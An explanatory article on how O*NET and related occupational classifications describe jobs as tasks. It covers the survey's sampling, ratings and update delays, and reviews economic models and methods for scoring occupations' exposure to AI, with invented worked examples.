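# Occupational task data: how O*NET works and what an equivalent for measuring human and AI work would require

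## Why jobs are described as lists of tasks

An occupational task dataset describes each occupation in an economy as a list of tasks, usually with ratings of each task's importance and frequency. The largest public one is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor funds. Careers advisers and employment offices use it to match people with work. Economists use it too, and most estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs start from its task lists. The lists show what an occupation involves, but not how people and machines divide the work. The question is what someone would have to record to know who, or what, does each task.

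### Jobs, occupations, tasks and skills

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines a job as a set of tasks or duties for one person to carry out. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar duties, so a payroll clerk at a bakery and a payroll clerk at a hospital have different jobs but the same occupation. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Reconciling a bank statement is a task, and knowing enough bookkeeping to do it is a skill. The distinction matters for automation because a machine can take over the task while the worker still has the skill.

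Governments give each occupation a code in a Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC. The American SOC sorts occupations by the work people do and, in some cases, by the skills, education or training they need, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*. Its 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations, and officials plan a revision for 2028. The British SOC sorts jobs by skill level, roughly how long a person needs to become fully competent, and by skill specialisation. It has 412 "unit groups" at its standard level of detail and 1,384 "sub-unit groups" at a finer level, which the ONS's *Overview of the extended Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) 2020* describes. The American and British codes do not match, so converting figures from one to the other requires a crosswalk, a table linking the two sets.

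### What a headcount leaves out

National statistics give the number of workers under each occupation code. Machines more often take over some of an occupation's tasks than replace the whole occupation, so these counts are not enough to measure their effect. Autor's example is the airport check-in counter, where machines now hand out boarding passes and assign seats, as gate agents used to do, while computers behind the counter help the same agents find alternative flights quickly. Issuing boarding passes has been automated, meaning a machine does the task in place of a person, while the flight search has been augmented, meaning a machine helps a person do it. Both changes happen within one occupation, and its code stays the same.

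Over a few decades such changes can remake an occupation. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) compares two entries for secretaries in the US government's careers handbook. The 1976 entry lists typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. The 2000 entry describes many secretaries as training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on work once reserved for managers and professionals.

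The three economists also estimated that shifts in tasks could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers in the US between 1970 and 1998. They attributed almost half of this effect to changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which headcounts alone would not show. Such changes seem to matter even more in Germany, where surveys ask workers directly about their activities. Autor reported that changes within detailed occupations account for most of the shift in tasks there between 1979 and 1999.

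### The task model

To reason about such changes, economists needed a model whose basic unit is the task rather than the worker. Autor and colleagues built one on the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is one example. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as computer code. Their examples in 2003 included driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque.

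In the model, output Q comes from a mixture of routine and nonroutine work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are in the same bracket because computers can fully replace routine workers. No firm will pay more for routine labour than the same work costs on a computer, so the routine wage falls when computing gets cheaper. Firms then use more routine work. This makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable, because there is more routine output to go with it, and some workers move to nonroutine tasks. People end up doing less routine work, even though the total amount rises.

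To test this, Autor and colleagues attached task ratings from a government dictionary of jobs to census and survey records covering 1960 to 1998. Industries that relied most on routine tasks in 1960 had taken up computers fastest by 1997. The researchers also scored occupations on scales where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score across workers rose 11.5 points for nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, and fell 8.7 points for routine cognitive work.

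The direction of these results looks fairly secure, but their strength is less certain because it depends on which ratings are used to measure each kind of task. The researchers had to use finger dexterity, for instance, to measure routine manual work. When they tried composite ratings instead, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the most recent decade. They said that a source designed to measure workplace tasks over time would have allowed a more complete test, but that the US did not have one.

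The "routine" label has also become a less reliable guide to which tasks machines can do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems learn implicit rules from large bodies of data, which lets them perform cognitive tasks that nobody could have programmed step by step. If "a machine could do this" is stored as a fixed property of a task, it will need repeated revision, whereas a dated record of who did the task does not become outdated in the same way.

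Later versions of the model do not draw a fixed line between routine and nonroutine tasks. Production requires a range of tasks, and the firm gives each one to whichever input does it more cheaply. Suppose a machine costs r an hour and completes a units of a task in that time, while a worker costs w and completes b units. The firm uses the machine when r/a is less than w/b. The choice therefore depends on wages and machine costs as well as on what the machine can do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots to build cars in Japan but used them sparingly in India, where the same robots were available but wages were about a tenth as high.

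*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses a model of this type to separate three ways in which technology changes the demand for labour. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). In the model, this last effect always raises the demand for labour.

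The gains do not necessarily outweigh the displacement. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces as much labour as an excellent one, but adds very little output to make up for it. Economists call this "so-so automation". Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. But they inferred these changes from industry-level data and did not observe tasks passing from people to machines.

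The basic model also leaves out how hard the adjustment can be for workers. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, it compares the economy before and after a technology arrives, and usually assumes that displaced workers move straight into other work. In practice, they may be unemployed for a while or lack the skills for the jobs on offer.

### How employment can rise while machines take over half the tasks

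An invented example illustrates the productivity effect. An occupation consists of 100 insurance clerks, who each work 40 hours a week and together handle 1,000 claims a week. Each claim involves four one-hour tasks: entering the details, checking them against the policy, telephoning the customer and deciding what to pay. When software takes over the entering and checking, each claim needs two hours of human work instead of four.

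| Situation | Human hours per claim | Claims a week | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Software does two tasks, claims unchanged | 2 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Software does two tasks, claims rise steeply | 2 | 2,400 | 120 |
| The same, with a new half-hour task of reviewing the software's work | 2.5 | 2,400 | 150 |
| No software, claims rise a little | 4 | 1,200 | 120 |

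If the number of claims stays the same, half the clerks lose their jobs. If cheaper handling leads the insurer to sell many more policies, and claims rise to 2,400 a week, employment grows to 120 even though the software does half of what the clerks once did. In general, when machines take over a share s of the working time needed for each unit of output, employment rises only if output grows by a factor of more than 1/(1−s). Output has to more than double if machines take over half the time, and grow more than tenfold if they take over 90%, which would be hard to achieve in most markets.

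In two rows of the table, the number of clerks rises from 100 to 120, once with software taking over half the tasks and once with no software. A statistician who saw only the number of clerks could not tell the two cases apart.

Something similar has happened in real occupations. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, followed two groups of American clerks whose work included many routine tasks that computers could perform. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $14.30 to $12.43. Over the same period, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

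Autor and Thompson's explanation depends on which tasks computers took over. For inventory clerks, these were largely tasks that needed training, such as computing prices. That left mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do. For accounting clerks, computers took over the simpler bookkeeping and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified. In an example Thompson gave MIT Sloan, the university's business school, satellite navigation meant taxi drivers no longer needed to know the streets, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

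Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, not just in a few well-chosen cases. They acknowledge that employment among accounting clerks may instead have fallen because the remaining clerks became productive enough to meet all the demand. Employment totals alone would not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

Most research on AI and jobs uses the term "exposure". An exposure score is an estimate of how far AI could assist with or perform an occupation's tasks, not a forecast of job losses. Both groups of clerks were exposed to computers, yet one of them nearly tripled in size.

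### Lists made for matching people to jobs

The task lists behind this research began as a response to the Depression. In 1933 the US Congress created a national employment service, which needed a common way of describing jobs so that its offices could match unemployed people with vacancies. The Department of Labor published the first *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the dictionary briefly defined about 17,500 jobs, grouped them into 550 clusters, and labelled each job skilled, semiskilled or unskilled. Government analysts compiled the later editions largely by visiting workplaces and rating what they saw.

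A review committee reported in 1980 that the dictionary's titles leaned too heavily towards manufacturing, and that nearly two-thirds of its descriptions rested on observation of fewer than two jobs. The last edition came out in 1991 with over 12,000 occupations, and much of its information dated from the 1970s, according to *Occupational Information Network* (2014), a short guide to the dictionary's successor, O*NET. The department first released O*NET in October 1998 with 1,122 occupations. Analysts supplied the ratings for the early versions, and surveys of workers later replaced most of them.

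O*NET kept its predecessor's purpose. The National Research Council found no formal mission statement for it, but noted that it was funded under the same 1933 law and concluded that a primary goal was to help employment offices assist job seekers and employers. It was also intended for students and careers advisers. These users mainly need to know what an occupation demands of a person. An adviser helping someone become a bookkeeper, for example, has little use for a history of tasks that bookkeepers no longer do.

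Researchers studying automation need that history and have to reconstruct it. Autor, who has used both databases for years, described himself as "only moderately comfortable" with them, partly because their designers did not intend them to measure tasks, and partly because researchers must choose among hundreds of rating scales, which leaves a good deal of room to pick those that suit their expectations. Autor and Thompson had to compare the dictionary's descriptions from 1977 with O*NET's from 2018 to find out which tasks had disappeared from each occupation. Almost all the wording had changed, even for work that apparently had not, so they converted each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between old and new. They counted a task as removed if nothing in the later list was close enough to it.

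This is an ingenious fix, and probably about the best anyone can do with the two texts. But a task missing from the 2018 list may have gone to a computer or to workers in another occupation, and the comparison can't show which.

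## How O*NET is built and updated

Since June 2001 the US Department of Labor has paid for a rolling survey of what American workers do. Staff draft a list of tasks for each occupation, largely from websites. RTI International, a research contractor, then surveys a few dozen workers or experts about the list, and their answers determine which tasks stay on it. Analysts rate the skills the occupation needs and sort its tasks into broader kinds of work. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks in release 31.0 (August 2026), or about 20 per occupation.

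### The list of occupations

O*NET uses its own version of the American SOC, called the O*NET-SOC, which splits some official occupations into narrower ones. The current version follows the 2018 SOC and has 1,016 titles, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Staff collect data on 923 of them. Most of the others are military occupations or catch-all titles such as "managers, all other".

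O*NET gives survey researchers the code 19-3022.00. The first six digits are the SOC code. The last two change from 00 to 01, 02 and so on where O*NET splits an official occupation into parts. Federal employment surveys count workers by the six-digit code, so they don't show how many people work in each part.

Each revision of the SOC disrupts O*NET's data. When O*NET moved to the 2018 edition, staff added 62 occupations and filled in 53 occupations with figures from older ones until new surveys could replace them. The revision planned for 2028 will probably require similar changes.

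Staff describe each occupation using a scheme called the content model, which covers tasks, skills, abilities, knowledge, work activities, working conditions ("work context"), and the habits and attitudes that suit a job ("work styles"). Workers or experts provide the data on tasks, knowledge, education, work activities and work context, while analysts provide the data on skills and abilities.

### Drafting the tasks

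The first draft of a task list comes from several sources on the internet, according to the sampling plan that O*NET filed with the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys. RTI prints the draft in a questionnaire with a definition of the occupation. Respondents mark the tasks that apply, rate them, and write in any that are missing. Staff consider these additions when they next revise the list.

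Between revisions, new work can enter the database as an "emerging task". In the latest O*NET release, 49 occupations had emerging tasks added or updated, according to the release notes. In 2025, staff also used ChatGPT to find tasks involving drones in 55 occupations, and subject experts checked the results.

Since release 29.0, in 2024, O*NET has kept a task on an occupation's list only if at least 25% of respondents call it relevant, up from 10%. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations whose ratings were already due for an update. A shorter list suits careers advisers, but the higher cut-off is a drawback for anyone tracking a new technology, because it excludes a task that one worker in five has taken up.

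### Finding the workers

RTI begins with a list of roughly 18 million workplaces from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. The list gives the industry and size of each workplace but not the occupations of its staff. RTI therefore takes 30 to 50 occupations that tend to occur in the same industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, and uses federal statistics on employment by industry to find workplaces likely to employ them.

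A workplace's chance of selection depends on how many useful workers it probably has. RTI gives workplace i a size score:

S_i = w_i × Σ_j (f_j × M_ij)

M_ij is the estimated number of workers in occupation j at the workplace, and f_j is the fraction of all workers in that occupation whom RTI wants in its sample. The sum covers all occupations in the batch. The weight w_i corrects for an earlier random draw that thins out the list.

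Suppose RTI wants to sample one in 10,000 carpenters and one in 5,000 plumbers. Ignoring w, a building firm with about 10 carpenters and 4 plumbers scores 10/10,000 + 4/5,000 = 0.0018. A firm with 10 carpenters and no plumbers scores 0.0010, so it is a little over half as likely to get a call.

The caller asks the firm about up to ten occupations and stops after finding five. A contact at the firm draws up a numbered list of the workers in each, and a computer picks line numbers at random, choosing at most eight workers from one occupation and 20 from the whole workplace. RTI reaches these workers only through the contact, who hands out the questionnaires. Each comes with $10 that the worker can keep without replying.

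Some plumbers are more likely to be sampled than others, so RTI weights their answers. Suppose a plumber's workplace had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, plumbing had a 1 in 2 chance of being selected there, and the plumber had a 1 in 4 chance of being selected within the firm. That plumber's answers would represent 1,000 × 2 × 4 = 8,000 plumbers. RTI then adjusts the weights for firms and workers who did not reply, and reduces the largest weights so that one person can't dominate an occupation's figures.

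To save money and calls, RTI need only sample from industries and firm sizes that together employ at least half of an occupation's workers. The programme tested this on 18 occupations by recalculating their ratings as if it had covered 50% of workers instead of at least 80%, and found no systematic difference. This is reassuring for average ratings but less so for AI use, which could differ between an occupation's usual employers and the unusual ones that RTI leaves out. The test also could not account for workers whom even the wider sample had missed.

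### When experts answer instead

For occupations that are too rare, too new or too scattered for this method, RTI uses "occupation experts", whom it finds mostly through membership lists of professional associations. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had some contact with the occupation in the past six months.

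Experts get $40 and fill in all the questionnaires, which take about an hour and a half. RTI aims for at least 20 usable replies per occupation. It does not weight them, because the experts are not a random sample of people doing the job.

Historically, experts supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations. In its case for renewing the survey, O*NET (2024) expected that share to reach 40% by February 2027 because fewer firms and workers were replying. Using experts keeps the database going at a reasonable cost. But a supervisor or trainer may describe how people are supposed to do the work, and members of a professional association may not be typical of the occupation. Both problems matter more for questions about whether workers use AI for a task than for questions about an occupation's core tasks.

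### What the ratings mean

Every respondent gets a task questionnaire for their own occupation and a short background questionnaire. Three longer questionnaires cover knowledge, generalized work activities and work context. A worker contacted through an employer gets one of these three at random, and an expert gets all three.

For tasks, O*NET uses the following scales.

| Scale | What the respondent answers | What O*NET publishes |
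|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the task is part of the job | Percentage who say it is |
| Importance | 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important) | Mean rating |
| Frequency | One of seven categories, from yearly or less to hourly or more | Percentage choosing each category |

O*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3.0. All other tasks are "supplemental", including any that are very important to those who do them but relevant to less than 67% of respondents. O*NET's *Task Ratings* now cover 911 occupations.

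An earlier version of O*NET's *Task Statements* lists seven survey researcher tasks as an example, all of them core. They include collecting data through interviews and questionnaires, consulting clients about what a survey needs, and checking progress with response-rate calculations. Six of the tasks have responses from 26 people, and the seventh has responses from 25. The source column shows that these respondents were occupation experts, but the counts appear under the heading "Incumbents Responding", which could lead readers to think that randomly chosen survey researchers had described their own jobs.

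With 26 respondents, at least 18 must rate a task relevant before it can be core. If only 17 do, the figure is 65% and the task is supplemental. Even if the 26 were a random sample, the margin of error around the cut-off would be about 18 percentage points either way, so a task near the cut-off could easily fall into either group by chance.

The figures are more precise for occupations that RTI surveys through employers. RTI aims for 20 replies to each of the three longer questionnaires and needs at least 15 to publish. All these workers rate the same tasks, and 60 replies would reduce the margin of error to about 12 percentage points, before accounting for the weights. Ratings from only one of the longer questionnaires are less precise. With 15 to 25 respondents, the margin of error is typically ±0.6 points on a five-point scale and ±0.9 on a seven-point scale, according to the sampling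 plan.

The frequency scale measures how often people do a task, not how long it takes, so it can't be converted into shares of the working day.

Before publication, staff remove about 10% of the returned questionnaires. Some are mostly blank, and others come from the wrong person, such as an office manager who has filled in a surgeon's form. Staff also look for respondents whose answers differ sharply from everyone else's in the occupation, and an analyst decides whether to drop them. This is sensible for describing a typical worker, but it might also remove someone whose job has changed early. The filing doesn't show how often this happens.

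### From tasks to work activities

Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, which makes it hard to compare occupations directly. Analysts therefore link the statements to detailed work activities, which several occupations can share. The detailed activities, about 2,000 in all, fall under some 330 intermediate activities, which fall under 41 generalized activities. For release 31.0, analysts revised the links in 205 occupations.

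At the top level, O*NET classifies survey researchers' task of conducting surveys and collecting data as "getting information". An actor's work on a script falls under the detailed activity "study scripts to determine project requirements", then the intermediate activity "study details of artistic productions", and finally the same generalized activity as the survey task. This top level omits much of the detail in the tasks. Software that transcribes interviews could save a survey researcher hours and do nothing for the actor, but both tasks are in the same top-level category.

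The generalized activities also have their own ratings. The experts on the survey researcher occupation rated "getting information" directly, in a separate questionnaire from the one on tasks. O*NET does not calculate that rating from the tasks below it, so it can be inconsistent with the task ratings.

### Why analysts rate the skills

O*NET has analysts rate skills and abilities because these are more abstract than tasks. The analysts use up-to-date information that workers supply about the occupation. In 2006, Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge compared analysts' ratings of skills with workers' ratings. They found no clear evidence that either group was more accurate, so the programme chose analysts for practical reasons such as cost.

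Analysts agree with one another far more than workers do. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) includes ratings by eight analysts of the skills that farm equipment mechanics need. All eight rated the importance of reading comprehension at 3. Their mean rating for the level of reading needed, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 2.88, with a margin of about 0.25. In the same document, 28 laboratory technologists rated the level of legal and governmental knowledge needed in their own jobs, and their mean was 2.47, with a margin of about 0.9.

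The narrow margin for the mechanics does not make that rating more accurate. Eight analysts with the same training who read the same job summary will tend to agree, even when the summary is out of date. The technologists' disagreement may partly reflect real differences between laboratories, which the analysts' ratings don't capture.

### How old the data are

O*NET publishes several updates a year, but new data from workers and experts normally arrive only in the August release. The August 2026 release added such data for 208 occupations, and 912 occupations now have some, according to O*NET's *What's New?* page. Staff updated task ratings for 205 of the 208, work activities and work context for 177, and skills and abilities for 157.

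At 208 occupations a year, updating all 912 would take about 4.4 years, but 2026 was an exceptional year. The table shows how many occupations had new survey data in recent August releases, based on the release notes and O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page.

| August release | Occupations with new survey data |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 100 |
| 2020 | 100 |
| 2021 | 100 |
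| 2022 | 80 |
| 2023 | 90 |
| 2024 | 80 |
| 2025 | 78 |
| 2026 | 208 |

The figure for 2024 leaves out 21 occupations that got only new skill and ability ratings. The average from 2022 to 2025 was 82 occupations a year, which implies an 11-year cycle. Including 2026 shortens the cycle to eight and a half years. The programme planned to publish 50 to 100 occupations a year from 2025 to 2027, which implies a cycle of nine to 18 years.

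The releases from 2019 to 2026 contain 836 updates in total. Even if staff surveyed no occupation twice in that time, at least 76 of the 912 occupations still have ratings from 2018 or earlier, and the average rating was three and a half years old when release 31.0 came out. The average is higher if they surveyed any occupation more than once.

The date next to each task in the file makes its data look a little newer than they are. The tasks for survey researchers are dated August 2025, the month of release. Each release contains data that staff collected and analysed over the previous 12 months, so some of the answers may be from 2024.

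For research on AI, the most important releases are those since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The four August releases from 2023 to 2026 have 456 updates, so at least half of the 912 occupations have task ratings that O*NET published before ChatGPT existed.

Only 78 of O*NET's 923 occupations had new answers from workers or experts in 2025. The programme's annual summary counts all 923 as updated that year because it includes any change, such as a new job title or a piece of software that employers had started to mention in advertisements.

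### Falling response rates and what the survey costs

Between June 2001 and the end of 2022, RTI sampled 404,984 workplaces and selected 375,895 workers. Of the eligible workplaces, 68% took part, and 63% of the selected workers replied. In 2020–22, those rates were 39% and 48%. Workers can reply only if their employer takes part, so the overall response rate is the product of the two rates. It was roughly 43% for the whole period but only about 19% in 2020–22.

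The O*NET programme says that other surveys have had the same trouble with response rates and that its own rates still compare well with theirs. RTI can adjust the weights for differences in industry, region or firm size, but not for anything it doesn't measure. If firms that are reorganising around AI are less willing to respond, the results will make work look more traditional than it is. There is no direct evidence that this is happening, but with a response rate of 19% it easily could be.

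To get enough participants, the 2024 filing raised the planned sample from about 3,000 workplaces a month to 4,430 and doubled the target for experts to 2,025 a year. It also proposed new experiments with payments. An earlier trial, covering about 10,500 workplaces, had offered the contact at each workplace an extra $20 and found no effect on whether workplaces or workers took part.

The survey costs the government about $9.7 million a year, of which $8.5 million goes to contractors. That is about $97,000 per occupation if it completes 100 in a year, or $194,000 if it completes 50. Respondents also give about 15,150 hours of their time, which O*NET values at $970,782. Employers' staff spend 9,020 of those hours helping RTI find workers, mainly by taking calls, listing workers and passing on forms. That is more time than the workers and experts spend describing their jobs.

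### What changed in 2025 and 2026

While the survey has had difficulties, the programme has begun using AI for some of its other ratings. Workers and experts used to rate work styles as part of the knowledge questionnaire. In December 2025 O*NET replaced those ratings for 891 occupations at once, using a method that combines AI and expert judgement. In February 2026 it updated the vocational interest profiles of 871 occupations, which describe the kinds of people the work tends to suit. *Updates to Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes for the O*NET Program* (Javalagi and Dahlke, 2026) describes that update. In May, O*NET used AI and experts together to produce ratings on 41 narrower interests.

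Nearly every occupation now has work-style ratings from the same date and the same method, which a survey of 80 occupations a year could not provide. It is less clear what these ratings measure, because a language model learns about an occupation from what people have written about it, quite possibly including older releases of O*NET, and may be slow to pick up changes that nobody has described yet. Task ratings still come from workers and experts. If AI supplied those too, researchers would be estimating AI's effect on jobs from AI-generated ratings of those jobs.

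The May release also reorganised the content model under three headings: Worker, Job and Market. Staff renamed many files and columns, and stopped updating the lists of physical tools and work values. In February, O*NET had cut its "job zones", which group occupations by how much preparation they need, from five to four and reassigned 325 occupations. A researcher who compares releases across these dates could easily mistake a new scale for a change in the work.

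In September 2026 the programme published a plan for a larger change, which would expand the list of work-context items from 57 to 81. The additions include remote work, digital collaboration, screen time and electronic performance monitoring. These would give much more information about the technology around a worker. None of the additions named in the announcement covers which tasks people have handed over to AI or now do with its help.

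### What became of the 2010 review

The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, reviewed most of this system in 2010. It asked the department to appoint boards of outside experts and users. It also called for research on the rating scales, how much the answers depend on who gives them, and how often each kind of data needs updating.

The rating scales have had the most attention. For skills and knowledge, respondents rate the level a job requires, using examples that show what points on the scale mean. The reviewers doubted that these examples worked well. In 2021 staff rewrote 89 of them for skills and abilities, and soon afterwards 60 more for knowledge and work activities. Since October 2024 the questionnaires on knowledge and work activities have used simpler markers for low, moderate and high. This probably makes the questions easier to answer, but it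 also makes earlier and later ratings harder to compare.

The programme has moved further from relying on a single source for its ratings. More occupations now depend on experts, and AI has become a fourth source alongside workers, experts and analysts. The file labels where each figure came from, so researchers can at least separate the figures by source.

O*NET updated its data more slowly after the review. From 2003 to 2010 it published new data from workers and experts for an average of 141 occupations a year. From 2011 to 2024 the average was about 102, and in 2025 the number was 78. In 2026 it was 208, the highest since at least 2006, but one year is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed.

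Outside scrutiny of the survey design also looks thin. The 2024 filing names one expert reviewer, the psychologist James Rounds of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed the previous version in 2021. A 60-day public consultation drew one comment. In June 2026 the Department of Labor issued a broader request for public advice, *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), on how to make O*NET more timely, more detailed and easier to combine with other data.

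## How task lists become AI exposure scores

O*NET's task lists and ratings contain almost nothing about what AI can do. To turn them into exposure scores, researchers first score each task, or each ability that an occupation requires, according to how far AI could help with it. They then average these scores for the occupation:

E_k = Σ_i (w_ik × s_ik)

E_k is the exposure of occupation k, s_ik is the score of task i in that occupation (usually between 0 and 1), and w_ik is the task's weight. The weights in each occupation add up to 1, so if they are all equal, E_k is the simple average of the task scores.

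O*NET usually supplies the weights as well. Some researchers use its importance ratings, others count core tasks twice, and a few estimate working time from its survey answers about how often tasks are done. The scores have to come from elsewhere, and the methods differ most in where they get them. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work. Sixteen used O*NET data, but their information about AI came from sources including crowdworkers, patents, job advertisements, language models and chat logs.

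### Frey and Osborne, and a reply

The best-known early estimate scored whole occupations rather than tasks. In *The Future of Employment*, first released in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt confident about. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness, and used it to predict a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

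Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a predicted probability above 70%. Many people took this to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to this in 2016. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and estimated a risk for each worker instead of each occupation. Many people in "high-risk" occupations reported tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. This lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk to 9%.

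The reply shows how much an estimate can depend on variation within an occupation. The 9% figure may still be wrong, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and so inherited any mistakes in the original labels. Both estimates also predate large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar tools.

### Linking AI to abilities and patents

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) scored abilities instead of tasks. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 abilities from O*NET, such as written comprehension. Paid online respondents said whether each application was related to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by their importance and prevalence in the occupation.

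Suppose an occupation needs only two abilities, written comprehension and stamina, and the links add up to 7 for written comprehension and 1 for stamina. If written comprehension has five times the weight of stamina, the occupation scores (5 × 7 + 1 × 1)/6 = 6. If stamina has five times the weight of written comprehension, it scores (1 × 7 + 5 × 1)/6 = 2.

This method assumes that if AI is related to an ability, it is relevant wherever people use that ability. A proofreader and a judge both need written comprehension, but a machine that reads well might take over much more of the proofreader's work. The score also doesn't respond to sudden progress in one application, because all ten count equally. Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would augment or replace labour.

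Michael Webb (2019) used patents to score tasks. A program extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. A task scored higher the more often its pairs appeared in the patents. Webb then averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighted by O*NET's ratings of importance, relevance and frequency.

With patents, nobody has to guess what AI might do, because inventors have already described it. But a patent on diagnosing disease doesn't show that the invention works as well as a doctor, or that any hospital would buy it. The method also depends on inventors and O*NET's staff describing the same work in similar words.

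### The time-saving rubric

Most current research uses scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without lowering the quality. The possible answers were:

- no exposure, if the model would save less time than that or make the result worse;
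- direct exposure, if ChatGPT or a similar general tool would be enough;
- exposure with added software, if the model alone would not be enough but somebody could build software around it that would be.

The study rated image tools separately but counted them as added software in the analysis. "Quality" here means that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

People rated all 2,087 detailed work activities then in O*NET, along with some of the task statements. The raters were the researchers and people with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated all 19,265 tasks. The researchers combined the ratings into three scores for each occupation, called alpha, beta and zeta. Alpha counts only tasks that are directly exposed, zeta also counts tasks that are exposed only with added software, and beta gives those software-dependent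 tasks half weight.

The headline result, based on beta, was that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was 3% on alpha and 49% on zeta.

### A worked example

Consider an invented occupation, lettings administrator, with five tasks.

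| Task | Rating | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property descriptions | Direct exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer routine email enquiries | Direct exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match rent payments to tenants' accounts | Exposure with added software | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Show people round properties | No exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check properties for damage | No exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, with equal weights | | 40% | 50% | 60% |

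Alpha is calculated as if the agency had a general chatbot and nobody built anything else. Zeta is calculated as if somebody had built working software that connects a model to the agency's accounts. Beta's half credit is a convention meant to reflect the extra investment that such software needs, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build it.

Beta also hides differences between occupations. An occupation whose five tasks all needed added software would have the same beta, 50%, but its alpha would be zero and its zeta 100%. The administrator could get help with two tasks immediately, while a worker in the other occupation would have to wait until someone built the software.

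The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the two directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other three were core, the administrator's scores would fall to 25%, 37.5% and 50%, even though AI could do the same tasks.

None of these percentages is the share of working time that AI would save. If the five tasks took equal time and AI exactly halved the time for the two directly exposed ones, an alpha of 40% would mean a saving of 20%. The saving could be larger, because a task counts as exposed if AI cuts its time by at least half, or smaller, if the exposed tasks take up little of the week.

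### How reliable the ratings are

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a task was directly exposed in 80.8% of cases. But each called only about 15% of tasks directly exposed, and two raters who chose that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and the humans' was only 0.22, though it was higher for beta, at 0.59. Small changes in the rubric's wording also affected the ratings. When GPT-4 used two versions of the rubric, its beta ratings agreed on 76% of tasks.

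Averages for whole occupations are more reliable than scores for individual tasks because some of the errors in the task scores cancel out. Eloundou and colleagues found close agreement between people and GPT-4 at the occupation level. But averaging can't remove errors that all the raters share, and the human raters were not a diverse group. They knew about language models but mostly didn't know about the occupations, and they usually couldn't see which occupation a work activity came from when they rated it.

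This caused some odd results. A casino cashier and an online merchant both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but only the cashier has to hand over cash. The researchers collected more ratings where people and GPT-4 disagreed strongly. Even so, barbers scored as fairly exposed when the tasks were not weighted by importance.

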